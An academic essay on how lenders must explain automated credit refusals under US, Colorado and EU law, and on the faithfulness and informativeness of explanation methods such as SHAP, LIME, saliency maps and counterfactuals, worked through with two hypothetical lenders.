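Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reasons". Under the regulation, it is expressly insufficient to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so the clerk who truthfully told our applicant that her score was above 0.5 would not have complied.

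Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. Lenders may choose how to select the reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable, for example, even if the problem was that she had moved in too recently. The main difference from the European standard is that an accurate list of factors can satisfy Regulation B, while the CJEU requires an explanation that lets the person understand what the company did with them.

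The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, published two circulars applying them to complex models. In 2022 it said that lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the closest reason on the government's sample form if it was not the real one. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would have to say more than "purchasing history".

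The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B remained in force, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the agency's public statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty. A lender might now feel freer to argue that it does, but would have trouble finding an exemption for complex models in the statute.

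The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. It applies when an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). After an unfavourable decision, the organisation that used the system has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The organisation must also tell them how to request more information, such as the system's name, its developer and the categories and sources of personal data used.

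She can ask to have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions. She can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the system.

The Act requires the reviewer to know the principal factors behind the output, but its provision on notices does not require the organisation to give them to the consumer. The reviewer may therefore know more about the reasons for the decision than the consumer who is complaining about it. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying the notices, and these could add detail.

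Colorado also gives organisations more protection for trade secrets than the EU does. An organisation can withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer it has done so, whereas in the EU it would have to let an authority or court see the material. For loans, a federal credit notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it contains everything the state law requires. A loan applicant in Colorado would therefore still get the principal reasons for the decision, but under federal law.

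### Ranking explanation methods against the AI Act

None of these laws requires a lender to use LIME, SHAP or any other particular method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to determine which methods come closest to meeting the AI Act's requirements. They chose ten methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys had cited, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness (whether the explanation stays the same when the input barely changes) and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one based on the literature. They did not run the methods on any models.

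A legal expert on the team decided which properties each part of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method's final score is its average rating across the three groups of properties. It gets no score if it explains the wrong thing, such as a model's general behaviour when the Act requires an explanation of one decision. For Article 86, SHAP's ratings work out at 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80.

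| Method | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules chosen with the help of SHAP) | 0.67 |
| CEM and DiCE (two ways of finding small changes that would alter a decision) | 0.67 each |
| LIME | 0.40 |

The table omits the methods that scored between DiCE and LIME. The scores for CEM, DiCE and LIME come from applying the published formula to the published ratings. SHAP also scored highest for the two other sets of duties the study considered, which concern developers' instructions to deployers (0.84) and technical documentation (0.76).

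Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. They also showed that the ranking holds when the legal weights change by up to 0.2. But they did not vary the ratings, and the order below SHAP depends heavily on them. If DiCE had received 2 for stability instead of 1, its score would have been 0.71, enough for second place.

SHAP's lead looks less impressive for our two lenders, because it gives the same values for both even though they follow different rules. The study gives SHAP only 3 out of 5 for how completely it covers the model's reasoning, but its legal analysis treats completeness as unnecessary for Article 86. That seems too lenient, because our applicant could hardly challenge the "main elements" of lender A's decision without knowing that neither of her problems alone would have led to a rejection.

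### Whether technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction"

Górski thinks that better methods of this kind would not solve the problem. In his view, developers created them to debug and improve models, and a bank that passes the results on to customers produces a "regulatory fiction", in which it complies on paper but the customer learns nothing she can act on. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages these methods highlighted as important. A borrower is unlikely to do better with a list of weights. He argues that even the full source code and training data would not be enough.

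Like Babic and colleagues, Górski wants justification instead. He compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may nearly always follow the expert, but has to give reasons beyond the expert's opinion. A bank that refuses credit should likewise set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the refusal.

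The CJEU agrees with much of his complaint. A bank that sent our applicant a page of SHAP values without comment would probably fail the requirement to be intelligible. So "regulatory fiction" fairly describes what some banks may do, but it is less fair as a criticism of the legal standard.

Górski's remedy fits the ruling less well. He separates how a decision came about from the reasons offered for it afterwards, and he thinks customers mainly need the reasons, whereas the judges asked for the procedure actually applied. CK had already received an account of equal weighting that did not match the result used against her, and a well-argued justification could have had the same defect. Górski suggests that language models might eventually write such justifications, with added rules to guard against invented facts. Those rules would need to require checking the text against the scoring model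 as well as the customer's file.

Technical methods are also more useful to consumers than Górski's conclusion suggests. He describes methods that identify steps a person could take to reverse a refusal, such as cancelling some credit cards. He is more persuasive on relevance. A lender could describe its procedure perfectly without explaining why a short credit history should count against anyone, and the ruling does not clearly require that explanation. Article 18(8)'s reference to the "significance" of the processing gives some support for asking for one, but courts have yet to settle how much.

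### What each lender would have to write

Suppose first that both lenders are American. Each could send the applicant the same notice:

> We have refused your application for credit. The principal reasons are: amount of debt; length of credit history.

Both notices would be accurate and appear to meet the standard in Regulation B, but they would mislead her if she used them to plan. She might reasonably assume that paying off the debt would improve her chances at either lender, when it would get her a loan at A and make no difference at B. Or she might spend years building a credit history before going back to A, which would have lent to her as soon as she cleared the debt.

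In the EU, lender A could write:

> Our automated system refused your application, and its score alone decided the result. It used two facts from our records: your debt is high and your credit history is short. We refuse people only when both are true, so you would have got the loan with either low debt or a long credit history. If our records are wrong about either fact, the result may be wrong too. You can contest the refusal, tell us your view and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

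Lender B's notice would need a different middle:

> Our automated system refused your loan application, and its score alone decided the result. It used two facts from our records: your debt is high and your credit history is short. We refuse people when either is true, so you would have needed both low debt and a long credit history to get the loan. The refusal may be wrong if our records are wrong about both. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, tell us your view and contest the refusal.

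Both versions follow the judges' suggestion of saying how a change in the data would have altered the result. But a careless lender could also follow it with a notice that is true at both A and B: "With low debt and a long credit history, you would have got the loan." At A, though, she needed only one of the two. To avoid this problem, a lender should state the smallest changes that would have reversed the refusal and say whether each would have been enough by itself.

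## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

If lender B sent our applicant lender A's notice by mistake, she could not tell. The notice is clear and names the right two facts, but it implies that paying off her debt would get her a loan, which is false at B. Somebody has to compare the explanation with what B's model does to catch the error.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a given input, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. If lender A told her that her income was too low, she might well believe it, even though the formula doesn't use income. A faithful explanation can also look absurd because the model has learned the wrong thing. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it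 was relying on snow in the background.

According to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), developers who focus only on accuracy tend to produce explanations that nobody can use, and those who focus only on appeal tend to produce explanations that have little to do with what the model did. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful to the model.

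### Three tests and two lenders

Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness, and these tests can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) illustrates this with three of them. In each, s(x) is the model's score in favour of the decision for input x. For our applicant, this is the refusal score of 0.9.

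Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, applies to feature attributions:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributed values and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input. φ·I is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. The average is taken over the changes the tester chooses, and a lower result is better.

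DeYoung and colleagues designed the other two tests for a reason R, meaning a set of inputs that the explanation picks out as important:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low sufficiency is good because it means R alone keeps the score nearly as high as before, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the score falls sharply without R. DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, where a tester can delete words. For a loan application, the tester "removes" a fact by resetting it to the reference value of 0.

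If "high debt" is the only reason given, an applicant to lender A with high debt and a long history scores 0.1, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the reason fails. An applicant with low debt and a short history also scores 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8 and the reason passes. At lender B, both altered applicants still score 0.9, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 0. The reason therefore passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test.

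| Reason | Lender | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | A | 0.8, fails | 0.8, passes |
| High debt | B | 0, passes | 0, fails |
| High debt and short history | A | 0, passes | 0.8, passes |
| High debt and short history | B | 0, passes | 0.8, passes |

These verdicts are all correct because "high debt" can mean two things. Sufficiency tests whether her debt was enough for a refusal, which is true at B but not at A. Comprehensiveness tests whether she would have got the loan without the debt, which is true at A but not at B.

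The measured accuracy of the SHAP values, 0.4 for each fact, depends on whether the tester resets the facts separately or together. If the tester resets one fact at a time, the score at A falls by 0.8, twice the predicted amount, and the score at B doesn't fall at all. The infidelity is 0.16 at both lenders, although the SHAP values underestimate the fall at A and overestimate it at B. If the tester resets both facts together, the score at each lender falls by 0.8, as predicted, and the infidelity is 0.

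Shanklin and colleagues also built a model with four yes-or-no inputs and three rival attributions for one of its outputs. Each of the three tests ranked a different attribution first, so an auditor's choice of test may determine which attribution is judged best.

### The choices inside a test

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to see what such a choice involves. They write the faithfulness of an explanation e as

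Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

where ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, and how often. The assessment rule ℓ determines how much the model's response to each comparison ω counts in the explanation's favour. A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging them.

Applying comprehensiveness to "high debt" takes only one comparison, between the original application and the same application with the debt reset. The assessment rule is the fall in the score. Another test, the area over the perturbation curve, uses the same rule but makes more comparisons. It removes the highest-ranked input, then the top two, and so on, and averages the falls in the score. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight existing tests into this scheme.

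Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the tests conflict because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is or because they measure the same thing with different errors. They think researchers share the requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, but that this requirement is incomplete until somebody specifies what the explanation claims. The lending example supports them, because better measurement would not reconcile the two verdicts on "high debt". But they find this agreement partly because their scheme covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs for different inputs. It leaves out anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation.

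One way to justify a choice of test is to look at what the explanation is meant to explain, which rules govern its content, and what purposes it serves. This approach has been tried on a procedure for writing American credit refusal notices that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

### How a bank proposed to choose its reasons

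The procedure first groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant would recognise. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and divides it among the factors using Baseline Shapley, the version of SHAP with a single reference case. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. The factors with the largest shares become the "principal reasons" in the notice.

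Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this amounts to ranking notices by a particular faithfulness test. The tester resets randomly chosen groups of factors to the reference values and records, for each group, how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's factors are in the group. The notice's faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers. A bank that uses the procedure is therefore ranking notices by this test, even if it never considered faithfulness.

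The reference should be an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to explain why an applicant was refused rather than approved and show her where she fell short. Similarly, one of the example methods in the official commentary on Regulation B compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their own illustration uses someone at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. A notice based on that reference would tell people how they differ from a strong applicant, so it may list different reasons.

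Joint effects are harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit raise her log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Late payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to her history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either her history or her credit use would lower her log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

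Ranking factors by what happens when each changes alone would fix this case, but it would leave lender B with no reasons to put in the notice, because changing one fact alone achieves nothing there. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using the Shapley ranking has to explain why shares of responsibility should decide what it discloses. They leave the assessment rule and the use of correlation for later work. A lender could avoid the problem in their example by giving "short history combined with heavy credit use" as a single reason, which would then rank first with 4 points.

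### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

All these tests keep the model fixed and change the input. Researchers can also change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. For image models, a common kind of explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map.

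One experiment replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. It was repeated on several networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was randomised. The maps from GradCAM did change, as did those of the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would move the score.

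Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after many of the model's layers had been randomised. But when the comparison took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately, which a person looking at the map could easily have missed.

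In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant, as a reader would expect from a working model. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, also produced pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps.

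Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. They probably failed earlier because the pictures had one central object, which left the maps little else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the tester randomises the weights.

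Researchers still use this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model, finds that randomising the weights changes the maps greatly, and takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model relies on. That inference is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

Adebayo and colleagues' advice, which applies beyond images, is to look for changes to the model that leave the explanation the same, and to reject the method if the task requires an explanation that reflects those changes. By that standard, SHAP is the wrong method for our applicant, since swapping lender A's formula for lender B's leaves her SHAP values unchanged.

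### Methods that disagree with one another

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

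"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" measures how much six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, disagree on models of criminal risk scores, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. One of its measures, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common. Others also compare the order of the inputs or whether each counts for or against the decision.

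On a neural network that predicted COMPAS scores from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the facts in negatively correlated orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had twenty inputs, and severe on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the level of detail. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

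Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In about a third of the answers, participants cited a method's theory or the date of its paper. In another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The others had rules of thumb or no answer. People who go by intuition are choosing the explanation they find more plausible, so a reviewer who expects a model to be fair could approve one that is biased.

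Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. At lender B, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives debt a value near 0 and SHAP gives it 0.4, and each value is correct for what its method measures. Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model, since LIME with equal weights matches SHAP at both lenders, yet neither method shows a difference between the lenders. This is a reason for caution about *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training models so that developers can control how much explanation methods disagree. Developers might welcome more consistent explanations, but they would still have to test them against the model.

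### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

A dishonest lender can make explanations unfaithful on purpose. LIME and SHAP run altered copies of a case through the model, and many of these copies look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this difference in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to build models that discriminate in decisions about real people but not on the artificial copies.

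Slack and colleagues tested the idea on records of 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The original, biased models relied only on race in the first two datasets and only on gender in the third. The researchers disguised each model with an unrelated input and counted how often this input replaced race or gender as the most important one in the explanation.

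| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

In one defendant's case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the coefficient for an irrelevant input rose from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the disguise used two unrelated inputs, it worked for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. The disguise also removed some of the bias the dishonest lender intended. The models designed to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the originals in only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for those designed to fool LIME.

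An infidelity test could easily miss this deception. If the tester alters cases the same way LIME does, the explanation will accurately predict the model's responses to those artificial cases, even though it is false about the real applicants. A regulator should therefore choose comparisons that look like genuine applications and also compare actual refusal rates between groups, which would have exposed these models at once.

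*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. But a lender can also mislead people unintentionally. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces deceptive explanations to malice, but also to the limits of the methods, the biases of readers and the priorities of organisations.

### Whether a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than these experiments suggest. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. In the usual sense, she argues, an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would be the first model in readable form, and nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and a person who receives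 one can't tell whether it is wrong. Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

Rudin adds that a second model can imitate the first one's outputs well and still misrepresent how the first one produces them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could use race to predict the model's outputs fairly accurately, and so wrongly suggest that the model predicts a man will be arrested because he is Black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She would call such results summaries or trends instead of explanations.

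Her argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not against every statement about a model. "With low debt, you would have scored 0.1" leaves out most of lender A's rule, but it is exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

Fleisher defends even imitations such as LIME. He grants that LIME computes a different function from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it, but argues that this doesn't prevent it from providing much understanding. Like Páez, he compares such explanations to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both models are false, but people still learn something real from them.

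According to Fleisher, a good idealisation makes the model simple enough to follow, sets the influence of unimportant factors to zero so that people can ignore them, and omits some important factors to bring out the pattern of interest. He argues that LIME can do all three, because it fits a simple weighted sum, gives unimportant inputs no weight, and concentrates on small changes, which an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

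He concludes only that nothing rules out success in principle for explanations of this kind. Trust in such an explanation still has to be justified as it is for a scientific model, for example by showing that it predicts well. He cites the work on disagreement and on fooling LIME and SHAP as reasons to worry that many current uses fall short.

That much seems right, but the reply holds for a particular explanation only if the people using the explanation know roughly where the simplification becomes inaccurate, and if its errors don't affect what they want to do. Scientists know when the ideal gas law is a good approximation. The LIME formula for lender A that counts all four kinds of applicant equally also qualifies, because it gets every decision right even though its scores are wrong.

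At lender B, LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives near-zero coefficients for the applicant's debt and credit history. A data scientist might correctly read these as meaning that neither fact makes a difference by itself. The applicant would probably conclude that her debt and credit history had nothing to do with the refusal, when they were the only reasons for it.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when an explanation's distortion is a legitimate idealisation and when it is a deception, and finds that leading explanation methods are prone to fail as idealisations. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that explanations can contribute to scientific understanding if researchers make them testable. A lender could make its explanation testable by stating what it predicts the model will decide for altered applications, then letting an auditor run those applications through the model.

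Fleisher is stricter when an institution owes somebody the reasons for its decision. He says that if a lender tells an applicant it refused her because her income was too low, low income has to be what actually drove the decision.

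## Judging how much a true explanation reveals

An applicant can know exactly what drove a decision and still not know what would change it. The SHAP values of 0.4 for high debt and 0.4 for a short credit history are correct at both lenders, but she can't tell from them whether clearing the debt alone would get her the loan, as it would at A but not at B.

### Counting what an explanation rules out

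Suppose she knows her own score and knows that someone with neither problem scores 0.1. She doesn't know a, the score of people with only high debt, or b, the score of people with only a short history. Each could fall on either side of the cut-off, so four patterns of decision are possible. For these scores, the SHAP formula reduces to

φ(debt) = ½ · [(a − 0.1) + (0.9 − b)] = 0.4 + (a − b)/2

φ(history) = 0.4 − (a − b)/2

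The two values are equal only if a = b, which means the lender treats both groups alike, either lending to both (as A does) or refusing both (as B does). The explanation therefore rules out two of the four patterns. The table compares this explanation with two other things a lender might tell her.

| Only high debt | Only short history | Fits "0.4 and 0.4" | Fits "low debt would have been enough" | Fits "neither change alone would have been enough" |
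|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | Lend | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lend | Refuse | No | No | No |
| Refuse | Lend | No | Yes | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | Yes | No | Yes |

The explanation "Low debt would have been enough" also leaves two patterns possible, but it settles whether she should pay off the debt. So the number of possibilities an explanation rules out is only a rough guide to how useful it is.

Unequal SHAP values can reveal more or less than equal ones. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, values of 0.8 and 0 mean that a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 0.2, so only one pattern is possible. Values of 0.6 and 0.2 leave three possible patterns, even though they look more revealing than equal values.

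The gap widens quickly with more inputs. Günther and colleagues point out that the SHAP values for a case with d inputs give d equations in 2^d − 1 unknown averages, one for each set of inputs that could be held at the person's own values. With twenty inputs, there are 20 equations and 1,048,575 unknowns.

### A definition of "informative"

Günther and colleagues turn this kind of counting into a general definition. They start with a class F of models, which represents what the recipient already knows. She might know, for example, that the lender uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of threshold questions such as "is income above £30,000?". When she learns her score f(x₀), she can discard every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation may let her discard more:

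F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the same explanation would be correct

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, which is a very easy condition to meet. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with the gradient. A tree's score is flat between its thresholds, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out trees with a threshold exactly at the applicant's income, but not trees with a threshold a penny away.

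Their definition of informative therefore concerns predictions for other people. Draw a random sample S of n cases and consider every combination of scores that the models in F_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, the models in F_explain cannot produce all of those combinations:

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

If they can almost surely produce all of them, she has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats any such sample. A method is fully uninformative for a class of models if this is true for every model in the class, almost every applicant and every sample size.

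Under this definition, a faithful explanation can be uninformative. "Your score was 0.9 because the model gave you 0.9" is faithful, but F_explain equals F_predict, so the explanation rules out no models beyond those the score already ruled out. How informative an explanation is also depends on what the recipient already knows. If she knows that the model is linear, the score and the gradient together determine it. If she knows only that the model is within some tiny distance of a linear one, the gradient is uninformative, because an imperceptibly small change in the model near her data point could give the gradient any value.

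### Results for four methods

The theorems concern continuous inputs that can take any combination of values. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests it applies to any case.

| Method | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models, even if their slope is bounded | Models whose slope and curvature are both bounded |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth, and sums of such trees with one tree per input | Trees whose depth is bounded |
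| Anchors | Trees of any depth, if precision is below 1 | Trees whose depth is bounded; trees of any depth if precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactuals that need not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous models and differentiable models | Trees whose depth is bounded; models with bounded slope, if the counterfactual's score is also given |
| Counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest | None of the classes studied | All three classes in the row above |

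The proof for SHAP shows where the dividing line comes from. The version of SHAP in the theorem fills in missing inputs from the whole population. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that match hers exactly in at least one input. If inputs are continuous, a random sample will almost surely contain no such case, because other applicants are unlikely to share her exact income, say £30,412.17, or her exact debt.

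For any rival model that gives her the same score, Günther and colleagues construct a tree that keeps the true model's scores wherever a case matches hers in some input, so that part of the SHAP calculation is unchanged. They draw a tiny box around each person in the sample and give that person the rival's score. Finally, they adjust the scores in an unused region until the overall average matches the true model's. The resulting tree gives the applicant the same SHAP values as the true model but gives everyone in the sample the rival's scores. Since this works for any such rival, her SHAP values do not rule out any way of scoring the sample.

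The construction needs a deep tree because each box uses up some of its branches. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K endpoints, and a large enough sample can use all of them. No region is then left for correcting the average, so the SHAP values do restrict what the tree can predict.

Gradients need a bound on curvature for a similar reason. If only the slope is bounded, it can still change abruptly, so a model can have the required slope at the applicant's data point and behave quite differently nearby.

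Anchors and counterfactuals can escape these limits because some versions describe a whole region of inputs. A perfect anchor guarantees the same decision for everyone who satisfies the rule, and a nearest counterfactual guarantees that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. At lender B, our applicant learns nothing new from "with low debt and a long history, you would have got the loan", because she already knows that people with neither problem score 0.1. If the lender adds that no smaller change would have been enough, she can rule out all but one pattern. But in practice, anchor searches usually accept a precision such as 0.95, and counterfactual searches rarely guarantee finding the nearest case.

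### How far the results reach

The negative results hold even when the lender is honest and the calculations are exact, and better wording can't restore information that an explanation lacks. They also hold for any finite number of explanations, though for anchors the proof requires that the rules don't overlap. If the model might be a tree of any depth, an applicant who pooled her SHAP values with those of a thousand others still couldn't rule anything out with certainty.

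Many loan files contain yes-or-no facts and rounded amounts, so people often match in some input, which the theorems assume doesn't happen. Günther and colleagues also study models that divide the inputs into a fixed grid of cells, which is closer to our two lenders, and there SHAP is informative. But it stops being informative in a two-input version where all the real cases lie on the grid's diagonal and the model's average score is already known. The lending equivalent is a population in which everyone has both problems or neither. The SHAP values would then depend on the scores the model would give people with only one problem, though the population contains none. Those scores still matter for recourse, because an applicant who clears only her debt would become the first such person.

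The distinction between bounded and unbounded complexity also matters less in practice than in the theorems, because every model on a lender's computer is finite. A credit model that adds up 500 trees, each six questions deep, could be rewritten as a single tree at most 3,000 questions deep. SHAP therefore counts as informative for someone who knows that limit, although it may rule out only a tiny share of the ways the model could behave. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries, which is what an applicant would most like to know.

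*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) provides some evidence of how much explanations reveal about a model. The researchers explained many of a model's decisions and, for each input, averaged the values the explanations gave it at different levels of that input. This produced a curve for each input, and they added the curves together to predict the model's scores for new cases. Across 13 datasets and four types of model, the curves from SHAP reproduced 80% of the variation in the scores and those from LIME 54%. When the researchers shuffled each curve's values, the SHAP predictions became worse than guessing the average score.

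These findings are compatible with the theorems because Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can rule out with certainty, whereas Selbæk and Hammer measured what usually happens with models trained on real data. A regulator with hundreds of explanations can therefore learn a good deal about a typical model, but the applicant has only one explanation and can't be sure that her lender's model is typical.

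Günther and colleagues restrict their claims to tabular data and leave text and images for later work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints when debugging or exploring data, where a wrong guess does little harm. Their results matter more when someone relies on an explanation they can't check.

### Adding a guarantee about stability

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose sending extra information with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity or on how quickly the explanation changes between similar cases. In their version for gradients, the lender also reports a radius r and a rate δ such that, within distance r of the applicant, the gradients at any two points differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. They prove that this makes gradients informative even when the recipient knows only that the model is smooth and its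 slope is bounded.

Take a third lender, C, whose refusal score depends smoothly on the amount owed. An applicant scores 0.9, and at her current level of debt the score falls by 0.05 for each £1,000 repaid. That slope alone can't tell her what repaying £10,000 would do, because it might flatten out after the first £100. Now suppose C guarantees that, anywhere within £10,000 of her current debt, the slope changes by at most 0.001 per £1,000. The straight-line prediction for a change of t thousand pounds can then be wrong by at most

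δt²/2 = 0.001 × 10² / 2 = 0.05

If she repays £10,000 and nothing else changes, her score will be between 0.35 and 0.45. Since C also refuses only scores above 0.5, she can count on approval as long as C keeps the same model.

The guarantee is hard to prove. Running the model on a few thousand nearby cases could turn up a counterexample, but finding none wouldn't be proof, so the lender would have to analyse the model itself or build it to meet the limit. The output of a model made of decision trees jumps at thresholds, so a limit on its slope would be of little use. For such a model, it would be more useful to guarantee how far each input could move without changing the decision.

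### Using an interpretable model from the start

A lender could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to disclose. If our applicant sees lender A's formula, only one model is left in F_explain. Rudin recommends interpretable models because she thinks explanations of black boxes are bound to be inaccurate, but the work on informativeness supports her recommendation even when the explanations are exact. But the lender has to disclose the formula. If the applicant sees only her own SHAP values, SHAP remains uninformative even for sums of one-input trees of any depth, which many researchers would call interpretable.

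The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) calls the restriction to interpretable models "often a severe limitation". But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that a surprising number of real datasets have models that are both simple and accurate.

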